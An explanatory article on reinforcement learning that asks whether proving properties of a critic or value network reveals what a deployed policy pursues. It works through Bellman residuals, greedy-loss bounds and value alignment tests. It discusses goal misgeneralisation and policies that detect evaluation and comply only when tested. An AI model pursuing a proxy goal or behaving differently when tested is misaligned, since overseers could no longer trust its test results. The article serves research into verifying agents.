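# Does verifying a critic or value network verify what the deployed policy pursues?

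## What are actors, critics and value heads, and which of them runs after training?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the pixels of a game screen or the joint angles of a simulated robot), takes an action, and receives a reward, which is a number its designers have tied to the task. The policy is the network or rule that maps observations to actions.

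Many agents also learn with a second network, which predicts how much reward lies ahead. Engineers can test that network and sometimes prove things about it. Verifying a network here means showing, by proof or by a test with stated error rates, that it has a stated property over a stated set of inputs. Whether verifying the reward predictor reveals what the agent pursues depends first on which networks still run after training.

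### Returns and values

Rewards can arrive long after the actions that earned them. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that in a video game the feedback on one action may come thousands of steps later. Agents therefore learn to maximise the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

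The choice of γ strongly affects how much distant rewards count. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) used γ = 0.997 for Atari games, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 74% of its full value. At γ = 0.9, it would count for almost nothing.

Four quantities predict the return. They differ in whose behaviour they assume and in whether they fix the first action:

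- V^π(s) = E[Rₜ | sₜ = s, π] is the return to expect from state s if policy π acts from there on.
- Q^π(s, a) = E[Rₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a, π] is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in s, whatever π would have done, and follows π afterwards.
- V*(s) and Q*(s, a) are the same two quantities under the best possible policy.

V^π is the average of Q^π over the actions that π would take, and V* is the maximum of Q* over all actions. Q* satisfies the Bellman equation, Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)], where s′ is the next state. This means the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best next action.

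Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives a reward of 3, and the episode ends after one press. A policy that presses each button with equal probability has V^π = 2, while the optimal value V* is 3. A network that outputs 2 is a perfect estimate of V^π but a poor estimate of V*, so calling a value network accurate means little without specifying which policy's value it estimates.

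An agent can use Q to choose actions directly by taking the one with the highest estimate, which is called the greedy policy. V only rates states, so an agent that has only V also needs a model of where each action leads before it can choose between actions.

### One training cycle

The terms "actor" and "critic" come from policy iteration, an older procedure that alternates between computing the current policy's value function and using that function to find a better policy. In large problems neither step can run to completion, so the two run together. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) explains that the policy is then called the actor and the value function the critic. A value network is any network that estimates future reward, and a critic is a value network used to train the policy.

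The most familiar actor-critic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced at OpenAI in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). One cycle of PPO runs as follows.

1. Several copies of the current policy act in the environment for a fixed number of steps, and the program records states, actions and rewards. The critic plays no part in choosing these actions.
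2. The program computes an advantage for every action on record, meaning an estimate of how much better the action turned out than the critic had predicted. The building block is δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), and the advantage adds up this term and later ones with shrinking weights: Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1.
3. Gradient steps change the actor so that actions with positive advantage become more probable and actions with negative advantage less so.
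4. Gradient steps also change the critic, to shrink the squared error between V(sₜ) and a target computed from the recorded rewards. The cycle then starts again with fresh experience.

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 4 to a state and 6 to the next state, there is no reward in between, and γ is 0.99. Then δ = 0 + 0.99 × 6 − 4 = 1.94, and the update makes the action that led from the first state to the second more likely.

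PPO limits the size of that push. The actor maximises the average of min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â), where ρ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective offers no gain for making a good action more than 20% likelier than it was. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 with no limit.

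PPO computes advantages first, then adjusts policy and value parameters together in one optimisation loop, as *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes. Textbook summaries often put fitting the critic before computing advantages. PPO's order matters for verification because the critic that exists when training stops has never been used to update the actor. The last advantages came from the version before it.

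The actor and critic may be separate networks, or they may share most of their layers and end in separate policy and value heads. Schulman and colleagues allow both designs and used separate networks in their robotics experiments. The choice affects what each part learns. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on Procgen, a suite of computer-generated video games, and measured what information the internal layers carried. When they separated the networks, information about which training level the agent was in rose by 35% in the critic and fell by 20% in the actor, although both received the same screen images.

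### What runs after training

The deployed policy is the whole procedure that chooses actions once the system is in use, including any search or planning. The table gives the usual arrangement for the best-known designs.

| Agent | Typical use | What chooses the action | What the value network does then |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Games, robot control | Policy network | Nothing |
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | Robot control | Policy network | Nothing |
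| DQN (deep Q-network) | Atari games | The highest Q estimate | Ranks the actions; there is no separate actor |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | Tree search | Scores positions inside the search, beside a policy prior |
| MuZero | Board games, Atari | Tree search over a learned model | The same, on predicted states |
| TD-MPC2 | Simulated robots | Planner over short action sequences | Scores what lies beyond the planner's horizon |
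| Language model trained with PPO | Chat, reasoning | The language model, which is the policy | Normally nothing |
| Language model trained with GRPO | Chat, reasoning | The language model, which is the policy | No critic exists |

Policies trained with PPO or SAC are ordinarily deployed without the critic. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (2023) describes a bidding system that works this way. Because its critic isn't deployed, the designers could give it more input features than the actor receives. In *EVOL* (2026), a system that recommends what a student should study next, the critic receives a simulated record of the student's mastery at each step, which no real tutoring system can observe. The actor receives only the student's mastery at the start. That critic could not run after deployment, and any property proved of it would concern inputs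 that never occur in use.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy that acts with some randomness and earns a bonus for it, and the critic includes that bonus in its estimates of returns. For evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues instead always use the policy's mean action, which generally scores better. The critic has therefore learned to evaluate a slightly different policy from the one in use.

In DQN, by contrast, the value network and a one-line rule make up nearly the whole deployed policy. The network of Mnih and colleagues has one output per legal action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and the agent takes the action with the largest output. In their evaluations, the agent followed this rule 95% of the time and moved at random the other 5%.

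Search agents such as AlphaZero use both a policy and a value estimate to choose each move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with two outputs for each board position: a set of move probabilities, which serves as the policy prior, and an estimate of the game's outcome. The search simulates lines of play, favouring moves that it has rarely visited, that have a high prior probability, and that have led to positions with high value estimates. AlphaZero then chooses its move based on how often the search visited each option.

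MuZero plans with a learned model instead of the game's rules, running 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested it on Atari with a single simulation per move, which amounts to choosing moves from the policy network alone, and it still played well. The weights were the same in both cases, but the value head influenced the move only with the larger search, so a description of the deployed policy has to include the search settings.

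Like AlphaZero, TD-MPC2 plans, but over continuous actions rather than discrete moves. The planner in *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) samples sequences of actions, runs each through a learned model, and scores it by the predicted rewards plus a discounted Q estimate for everything after the last step. It carries out the first action of the plan, then plans again. The agent also contains a policy network, trained to maximise Q, but this supplies only some of the candidate sequences. "The TD-MPC2 policy" can therefore mean either this network or the full planner, and *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025), which tested the two separately, found a gap in performance between them.

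*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the PPO set-up for language models as a trainable policy, a frozen reference model and a trainable value model, or critic. Users normally get only the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no value model even in training, and takes its baseline from the scores of a group of sampled answers. This removes a large model from training, since the critic is typically as big as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

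The label "actor-critic" is not enough to determine which network runs after training. Some 2026 designs for robots and games use the critic to help choose actions at deployment rather than to train the actor. In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the actor learns only by imitating recorded behaviour and is then frozen. At deployment, the critic ranks the actions the actor proposes. In *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy builds each action gradually from noise, and the gradient of a value network steers every step. Both papers call the network a critic, though "value network" would be more exact because it trains no policy. Anyone who wants to know what verifying a value network covers has to check the code that picks the action.

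### Two meanings of "pursues"

One way to define what a policy pursues is by its behaviour alone. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) call the reward function used in training the intended objective, and the reward function the agent appears to optimise in a changed environment its behavioural objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. For example, they trained a mouse in a maze with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the upper right corner, navigating the maze as skilfully as before.

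To separate this from plain incompetence they borrow a test from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. A device is a system best described by its input-output mapping, an agent one best described by a function it optimises. For a recorded trajectory τ, the test compares two probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The left-hand sum runs over reward functions R and uses the trajectory's probability under an agent optimising R. The right-hand sum runs over fixed policies d, with no goal assumed. The prior weight in both sums is η. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its trajectories there. Bayes' rule then gives the reward functions that best explain the behaviour.

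In a small gridworld, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that headed for the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a useful prior over objectives is hard to define, so for realistic systems the test is more useful for defining an agent than for detecting one.

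The other way to define a system's goal is by how the system works internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". People have optimised bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap doesn't search for anything, so it has no goal in this sense.

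A network can have a behavioural objective without containing an explicit one. For example, a game-playing network might have learned only to move right and jump over obstacles. A reward for moving right would explain its trajectories very well, so the network would have a behavioural objective, but no part of it need compare options by how far right they lead. Conversely, a network might contain an explicit objective that its behaviour does not single out, because another objective recommends the same actions in every situation anyone has tried. Langosco and colleagues also make this distinction. Goal misgeneralisation can happen without any internal search, and their experiments do not show that such search took place.

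A certificate for a value network covers only the function that maps states, or states and actions, to numbers. A separate network with its own weights may choose the actions, and the two can disagree. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic of one PPO agent had learned different proxies for the reward in CoinRun, a platform game. Even when the value network helps choose actions, the choice may also depend on a policy prior, a learned model and a search procedure, which the certificate doesn't cover. What, then, does a proof about the value network establish about the deployed policy's goals, in either sense of the word, and how does the answer depend on the way value estimates are turned into actions?

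## What does a verified critic prove?

When engineers report that they have verified a critic, they may mean any of four things:

- It fits the returns in a sample of recorded behaviour.
- It equals V^π, the expected return of the trained actor, in every state of some set.
- It equals V*, the expected return of the best possible policy, in every state of that set.
- It ranks outcomes as the designers intend.

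The differences matter most for agents such as PPO and SAC, which run without their critic after training. The same proofs establish much more about DQN, which acts on its value estimates.

### One corridor, four certificates

For example, suppose an agent starts in cell 2 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4 from left to right. A coin lies in cell 0 or cell 4, and the agent can see which. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In training the coin was always in cell 4, and the actor learned to go right whatever it sees. When the coin is in cell 0, the agent still walks to cell 4 and keeps pushing against the wall.

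The best policy reaches the coin on its second step whether the coin is on the left or the right, so V* at the start is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in both cases. V^π at the start is 0.9 when the coin is on the right and 0 when it is on the left.

| What the engineers established | Critic's output at the start, coin right | Critic's output at the start, coin left | Does this expose the actor's failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
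| It fits the returns from training | 0.9 | Anything | No |
| It equals V^π | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| It equals V* | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| It ranks outcomes as intended | Any number, if coin beats no coin | Any number, if coin beats no coin | No |

A proof that the critic equals V* would be correct and would give no sign of the failure. The same proof would go through if the actor always went left, or never moved. The Bellman equations for the two value functions show why:

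V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) E[r + γV^π(s′)]

V*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV*(s′)]

The equation for V^π contains the actor's probabilities π(a | s), so checking it requires the actor, or at least its action probabilities in every state under test. Checking the equation for V* requires only the environment and the reward function, because the actor's probabilities don't appear in it. Some verification methods do include the policy. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) presents one that checks a value network against the dynamics of a system that a given policy is already controlling.

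A proof that a critic correctly estimates V^π applies only to the policy π. PPO's final critic estimates the value of a slightly older policy, because the actor changes during the critic's last round of updates. SAC's critic evaluates a more random policy than the deployed one.

Even a valid proof about V^π establishes only how much reward the actor collects. If another actor stood still whenever the coin was on the left, its V^π at the start would also be 0. A perfect critic would therefore assign the same value to both actors, even though standing still is incompetence and walking to the far wall looks like goal misgeneralisation.

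The critic's estimate and the actor's performance can be measured separately. *Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) compares three values on control problems with known solutions: the true optimal value, the critic's estimate, and the value the actor achieves in simulation. The critic's estimate and the simulated value mostly matched well. But on one problem the actor's actions were much closer to optimal, on average, than on another, while its achieved value fell further short of the optimum, so closeness in actions and closeness in value also need to be measured separately.

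Verifying a critic also doesn't show whether the reward matches the designers' own ranking of outcomes. Suppose there is a vase in cell 3, the coin is on the right, and the agent can pass the vase in one step, either carefully or by knocking it over. The reward ignores the vase, so a careful actor and a clumsy one both have V^π = 0.9 at the start. V* is also 0.9, so no proof about either value function could distinguish the two actors. The designers would prefer the vase intact, but a critic that gave lower values to states with a broken vase would fail both checks, because its outputs would no longer match the returns under the reward as written. More verification against this reward would not help, but a better reward function would. If the designers add a penalty of 0.5 for breaking the vase, the clumsy actor's V^π drops to 0.4 while V* stays at 0.9.

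### How a small residual can hide a large error

In a large environment nobody has V^π or V* to hand for comparison with the critic. Verifiers check the Bellman equation instead, since its two sides involve only the critic's own outputs, the rewards and the next states. The difference between the two sides is the Bellman residual, or Bellman error. For a critic Q that estimates Q^π, it is

B(s, a) = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)],

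where the policy π supplies the next action a′. If B is zero for every state and action, then Q equals Q^π exactly. In practice it is only small, or zero only on the data, and Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, worked out how little that can mean.

Write Δ(s, a) for the value error, Q(s, a) − Q^π(s, a). A short calculation gives

B(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γE[Δ(s′, a′)].

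The residual is a difference between errors, so errors with the same sign cancel. If γ = 0.99, a critic that overestimates every value by 1 has a residual of size 0.01 everywhere. A critic that is off by +1 or −1 at random is just as accurate, but its residuals average about 1 in size, a hundred times larger.

Conversely, the value error in a state is 1/(1 − γ) times the average residual over everything the policy goes on to visit, with later visits discounted. If the largest residual has size C, the largest value error lies between C/(1 + γ) and C/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, if the largest residual is 1, the largest value error could be as small as about 0.5 or as large as 100. Fujimoto and colleagues trained value networks on a single run of a simulated robot and came close to both ends of that range.

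The argument so far assumes that the verifier can compute residuals everywhere. The problem is worse with a finite sample. In the earlier corridor example with the coin on the left, the right-going actor's true value is 0 in every cell. Suppose the critic ignores the coin's position and outputs 0.9 in cell 2, 1 in cell 3 and 1.11 in cell 4. The step from cell 2 to cell 3 has residual 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, and the step from cell 3 to cell 4 has residual 1 − 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 0. A tester who recorded only these two steps would find that the critic satisfies the Bellman equation, even though its value at the start is wrong by 0.9. The residual is noticeably above zero only when the actor pushes against the wall and stays in cell 4, where it is 0.11, a tenth of the value error in that cell.

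Fujimoto and colleagues prove in general that if the policy can reach a state-action pair missing from the data, infinitely many wrong critics have zero residual on all of the data. Such a critic can assign the missing pair whatever value makes its values for the recorded pairs look consistent.

They also checked how often this happens with ordinary networks and settings. On five simulated robots, they took a fully trained expert policy and trained separate networks to predict its returns, using data from the expert or from noisier versions of it. One method minimised the residual directly, while the other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fitted the network to targets computed from an older, frozen copy. The simulators are deterministic, so the residuals could be computed exactly. On the humanoid robot with the noisiest data, the direct method had a much lower mean squared residual than fitted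 Q-evaluation (0.07 versus 484) but a much larger value error (63% of the average true value versus 10%). Choosing the network with the lower residual would therefore have meant choosing the one with less accurate values.

The residual did correlate strongly with value error on data from the expert itself and among networks trained by the same method. This supports using it as a training signal, but not citing a low residual as evidence that a particular critic is accurate.

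The sampled residual covers only the states and actions in the data. A lemma in *Schrödinger–Föllmer Actor–Critic* (2026) bounds the root-mean-square value error by √C/(1 − γ) times the root-mean-square residual on the data, where C limits how much more heavily the policy's future visits can fall on any state and action than the data do. If the policy goes where the data never went, no finite C exists and the bound no longer holds. Anyone who tests the corridor critic only with the coin on the right has this problem. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) summarises earlier work on policy search, which found the residual a poor proxy for performance unless the data matched the states that the optimal policy visits.

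Randomness in the environment also makes the residual hard to measure. The residual contains an average over possible next states, but a recorded transition shows only one of them. Squaring the difference for that one state adds the environment's noise to the result. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that the expected squared residual therefore cannot be estimated from recorded data without further assumptions.

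A good fit to training targets is even weaker evidence. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (2018) examines the value networks of policy-gradient agents, the family that includes PPO. The networks fit their training targets well, even on unseen data, which is the check an engineer would normally run. But their estimates were off by about 50% when compared with the true value function.

Proof can replace sampling when the system is small. In *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) start with a network whose residual is below a threshold at randomly chosen points. They run a solver that searches the whole continuous domain for any point where the residual exceeds the threshold. If the solver finds one, they retrain the network on fresh samples near it and search again. Once the solver proves that no such point exists, a theorem bounds the network's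 distance from V*, which in their problems describes which states can reach a target region. If the residual is at most ε₂ throughout the domain and the error at the final time T is at most ε₁, the network at time t is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of V*. Their worked example has two state variables, position and velocity.

Liu (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions*, obtains a similar result for continuous-time control problems that minimise a running cost. If the residual is at most a fraction ε of the running cost at every point of a suitable region, the network's error is at most the same fraction of V*. The residual must shrink along with the cost because these problems have no discounting. Liu constructs a system in which the residual can be kept below any chosen positive limit but still adds up to infinity along every path that starts away from the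 resting point.

For a pendulum, a network with 400 hidden units passed the check with ε = 0.00022 in about two minutes on one data-centre GPU. Doubling the network's size lowered ε to 0.00014 and raised the time to about eleven minutes. The pendulum also has only two state variables, whereas an Atari screen has thousands of pixels. Liu notes that the check remains hard in higher dimensions.

### Acting greedily on the verified values

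Even if a proof places the critic within ε of V* in every state, it doesn't show that the agent acts greedily on the verified values. Any conclusion about the agent's behaviour requires that additional premise.

When the premise holds, a classic theorem applies. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that a policy which is greedy on such a critic falls short of the optimal return by at most

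2γε / (1 − γ)

in any state. The proof is short enough to give here. Take the state where the shortfall is largest, and call that shortfall L. The greedy policy chose some action b there because b looked at least as good as the optimal action a. The critic may have undervalued the states that a leads to by ε and overvalued those that b leads to by ε, so choosing b costs at most 2γε. After that step the agent is in a new state, where its shortfall is again at most L, discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

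At γ = 0.99, the permitted loss is 198ε. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as a 1% error in the values leading to at most a 198% error in the policy's value, and calls the bound pessimistic but finite. If the agent is greedy on Q estimates, as DQN is, the limit is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε. If the verifier knows only that the V* residual is at most δ, ε can be as large as δ/(1 − γ), which raises the permitted loss to 2γδ/(1 − γ)², or 19,800δ at γ = 0.99.

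The ε in these bounds is the distance from V*, or from Q* in DQN's case. A PPO critic learns to estimate V^π, which can be far from V*. In the corridor with the coin on the left, a perfect V^π critic outputs 0 in cell 1, where V* is 1. Its ε is therefore 1, and the theorem's bound on the loss is 18, although no return in this task exceeds 1. So a certificate of accuracy for V^π, however tight, can't directly supply the theorem's ε.

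If a critic equals V* exactly, then ε = 0 and the theorem permits no loss. The corridor's actor still loses 0.9 whenever the coin is on the left, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the theorem applies to greedy agents and this actor isn't greedy. The actor never compares the values of its options. A greedy agent in cell 2 would compare 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for going left with 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 for going right, and would go left.

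One can extend the theorem to policies that are only roughly greedy by measuring how far they depart from greedy choices. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* add a term η/(1 − γ), where η is the most the policy gives up in any single step, according to the verified values. For the right-going actor, the worst step is in cell 1 with the coin on the left, where moving left is worth 1 and moving right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This makes η = 0.19 and the bound on the loss 1.9, which is above the actual loss but too large to be useful. The performance difference lemma gives the exact loss by adding up what the actor gives up along its own path. Both methods require examining the actor's choices state by state, which means checking the actor as well as the critic.

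The bound is also loose for greedy agents. A greedy agent that starts in cell 2 with the coin on the left collects the coin whenever its critic's errors stay below 0.095, but the theorem guarantees it some reward only when they stay below 0.05.

The premise holds by construction for DQN, except when it makes an occasional random move. Liu's controller satisfies the premise exactly, because a formula computes each control input from the slope of the verified value network. Liu can therefore certify the controller as well as the network. The controller's cost exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction 2ε/(1 − ε), which is under 0.05% for the pendulum. With PPO and SAC, training pushes the actor towards actions that the critic's estimates favour, but nothing in the deployed system forces the actor to choose those actions in states unlike those it was trained on.

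Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss of return need not mean near success at the task. If γ were 0.1 in the corridor, V* at the start would be 0.1, and an agent that never reached the coin would lose only 0.1. Someone who read "within 0.1 of optimal" on a certificate would probably not guess that the agent never reaches the coin.

If the agent acts greedily on an accurate V*, its behaviour is optimal for the training reward to within a known loss, and that reward is one objective that explains the behaviour. The designers still have to find out whether the reward leaves out the vase.

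### Tests for rational agents

A separate line of work starts from the agent's goal and studies what a tester would need to learn to be sure of it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) imagine a human with a reward function R who gives a robot something like a driving test. The robot is aligned to within ε if, in every state, the return it would earn under R is within ε of the best possible, and exactly aligned if ε is 0. This definition concerns behaviour, so the robot may have a different reward function R′ and still pass, provided every policy optimal for R′ is also optimal for R.

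Most of Brown and colleagues' positive results assume that the robot is rational, meaning that there is a reward function R′ such that the robot only ever takes actions that maximise Q* for R′. This is the greedy premise with the robot's own optimal values in place of the critic's. They point out that rationality alone excludes no behaviour, because all actions are equally good when the reward is zero everywhere. The assumption is useful because it ties the answers a robot gives about R′ to the actions it will take.

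They also assume that both reward functions are weighted sums of the same known features. Under these two assumptions, an efficient test can establish exact alignment if the human can ask about any one of the following:

1. the weights in R′;
2. the reward R′ assigns to particular states;
3. the robot's optimal values, V* and Q* for R′;
4. which of two trajectories the robot prefers.

The test is a set of inequalities. For each state, the human takes an optimal action and a worse one, works out how much of each feature the agent would go on to collect after each, and subtracts the second result from the first. The robot's weights must give every difference a positive score. In the corridor, let the features be reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. The designers' weights are (1, 0), and an agent that only wants to reach the right-hand end has weights (0, 1). In cell 3 with the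 coin on the left, moving left leads to 0.81 of the coin feature and none of the other. Moving right and then turning back leads to 0.656 of the coin feature and 1 of the other, so the difference is (0.154, −1). The designers' weights give this difference a score of 0.154 and pass, while the other agent's weights give it −1 and fail. With the coin on the right, as in training, an agent always collects both features together, so both sets of weights pass every comparison. A test restricted to the training situations therefore could not distinguish the two here.

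Asking about optimal values works because the Bellman equation can be run backwards:

R′(s) = Q*(s, a) − γE[V*(s′)].

Therefore, k(d + 1) value queries are enough to recover the robot's reward if there are k features and each action has at most d possible next states.

The theorem doesn't justify certifying an agent by recovering a reward from its critic's values and checking that reward against the designers'. The corridor agent whose critic equals V* passes this check, since the recovered reward is exactly the designers' and every inequality holds, but its actor still walks into the right-hand wall. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only robots that act optimally for the reward behind the values they report. In an actor-critic agent, the reported values come from one network and the actions from another. Only the rationality assumption connects them, and it is false for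 this agent.

Brown and colleagues prove that without that assumption, a tester who can only watch the robot act cannot verify alignment exactly from any finite number of sampled actions, even with finitely many states and actions. A policy that sometimes chooses badly may happen to choose well every time the tester looks. For example, an agent that goes the right way with probability 0.99 passes 100 checks in a row about 37% of the time. A test with a stated error rate is still possible, and a tester who can read the exact action probabilities in every state of a finite environment can verify alignment with certainty. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a related limit for policies that can detect evaluation: finite tests can show only that a policy is one of those that comply when tested.

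Brown and colleagues also tried approximate tests. In small grid worlds, one of three methods for choosing which states to ask about reached nearly perfect accuracy from the robot's actions alone. In a driving simulator, both sides answered only questions about which trajectories they preferred. When a program with a known reward stood in for the human, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. A test built from real human preferences in a pilot study was 72% accurate.

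Their most surprising theorem shows that two designed environments are enough to establish that a rational agent is aligned to within ε across an infinite family of environments. The tester rescales rewards so that the designers' worst state scores 0 and their best scores 1. In both test environments, every other state offers a choice between staying put and a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. In one environment, the tester sets the probability of reaching the best state slightly below the designers' score for the current state, and the agent must always stay. In the other, the probability is slightly above that score, and the agent must always gamble. For a state that scores 0.6, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the two probabilities are 0.595 and 0.605, so an agent that chooses correctly must score that state between those figures. Similar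 bounds hold for every state, which keeps the agent's reward function close enough to the designers' that it cannot lose more than ε in any environment of the family.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The tester must be able to build arbitrary environments and see the agent's entire policy in each, so each of the "two queries" reveals what the agent does in every state. The environments may differ in their actions, dynamics, discount factors and starting points, but they must share the same states and reward function. The agent must also be rational for one fixed reward throughout, which means finding the optimal policy in any environment, including two made up entirely of gambles. The corridor's actor does not meet this condition, since it could not find the optimal policy in its own corridor once the coin had moved.

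## How does the critic shape the policy during training?

PPO's deployed actor runs without its critic, but the critic was used in nearly every update that produced that actor. Whether a verifier can expect a sound critic to train a sound actor, or a flawed critic to leave traces in the actor, depends on how the algorithm uses the critic's estimates. In the simplest design, the critic's errors cancel out of the average update.

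### Why a wrong baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO move the actor's weights in the direction that raises its expected return. That direction is an average over the states and actions that the actor produces:

∇J = E[∇log π(a | s) · Q^π(s, a)]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the actor's weights, and ∇log π(a | s), called the score, is the change in weights that makes action a more likely in state s. The program multiplies each action's score by the return that followed, so the update most strongly favors actions with high returns.

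A baseline b(s) is a number, the same for every action in a state, that the program subtracts from the return before multiplying. In actor-critic training, the critic's output V(s) is the baseline. Subtracting it changes the average update in state s by −b(s) times the average score, and the average score is zero:

Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses ∇log π = ∇π/π, and the last uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. The proof doesn't require b to be accurate, so b could be the exact V^π or the output of an untrained network. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove a more general version in which the baseline may depend on everything that happened before the action.

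A bandit, a task with one state and a few actions called arms, gives a numerical example of the effect. Suppose there are two arms, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the actor pulls each with probability 0.5. The actor has a single weight θ and pulls the better arm with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score is 1 − p = 0.5 for the better arm and −p = −0.5 for the worse one.

| Baseline | Update after the better arm | Update after the worse arm | Average update | Standard deviation |
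|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 (the true value) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 100 | −49.5 | 50 | 0.25 | 49.75 |

With a baseline of 100, pulling the better arm makes that arm much less likely, and pulling the worse arm makes the better one much more likely. The average update is still exactly 0.25, but single updates are so noisy that the program would have to average about 40,000 pulls to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. With a baseline of 0, one pull is enough.

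A well-trained actor can have a poor critic. Given large enough batches, an actor trained beside a critic that always outputs 100 would still learn to pull the better arm. Testing the critic would then show an error of 99 but provide no information about the actor.

The true value is not always the least noisy baseline, either. *ABC* (2026) shows that in the same bandit, once p exceeds 2/3, subtracting the exact value makes the updates noisier than subtracting nothing, with 64 times the variance at p = 0.9. The baseline that removes all the noise in this bandit is 1 − p, or 0.1 when the true value is 0.9, so a critic tuned to minimise noise would fail any test of accuracy. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) attributes the difference to the least noisy baseline giving more weight to actions with large scores, whereas an ordinary critic only predicts the return. It also finds that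 the least noisy baseline can make learning slower and less stable than the ordinary one.

The proof assumes that the critic affects the actor only through b(s). If the two networks share layers, training the critic also changes weights that the actor uses. In most algorithms, the update itself also violates the assumption.

### Bootstrapping lets the critic's errors through

Collecting the critic's outputs in PPO's advantage formula gives

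Âₜ = −V(sₜ) + Σₖ (γλ)ᵏ [rₜ₊ₖ + γ(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁)],

where k runs from 0 upwards. The term −V(sₜ) is a baseline, and its errors cancel on average. The values inside the sum are predictions for states that the agent reached after acting, and they stand in for rewards further along. This substitution is called bootstrapping. Because different actions lead to different states, errors in these predictions can favour one action over another, and no amount of averaging removes them.

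At λ = 1 the predictions drop out of the sum. Schulman and colleagues show that the update is then unbiased however wrong the critic is, if the program records whole episodes. If recording stops earlier, the update still uses the critic's value for the last state. With λ below 1, the update is biased whenever the critic is inaccurate.

Typical settings are γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. A reward 50 steps ahead then enters the sum with a weight of 0.05, instead of the 0.61 it would have from discounting alone, and the estimate relies on the critic's predictions for the rest. If the critic overestimates the value of every state along one long route by 1 and is right about every other state, the estimated advantage of the action that leads onto that route rises by about 0.83.

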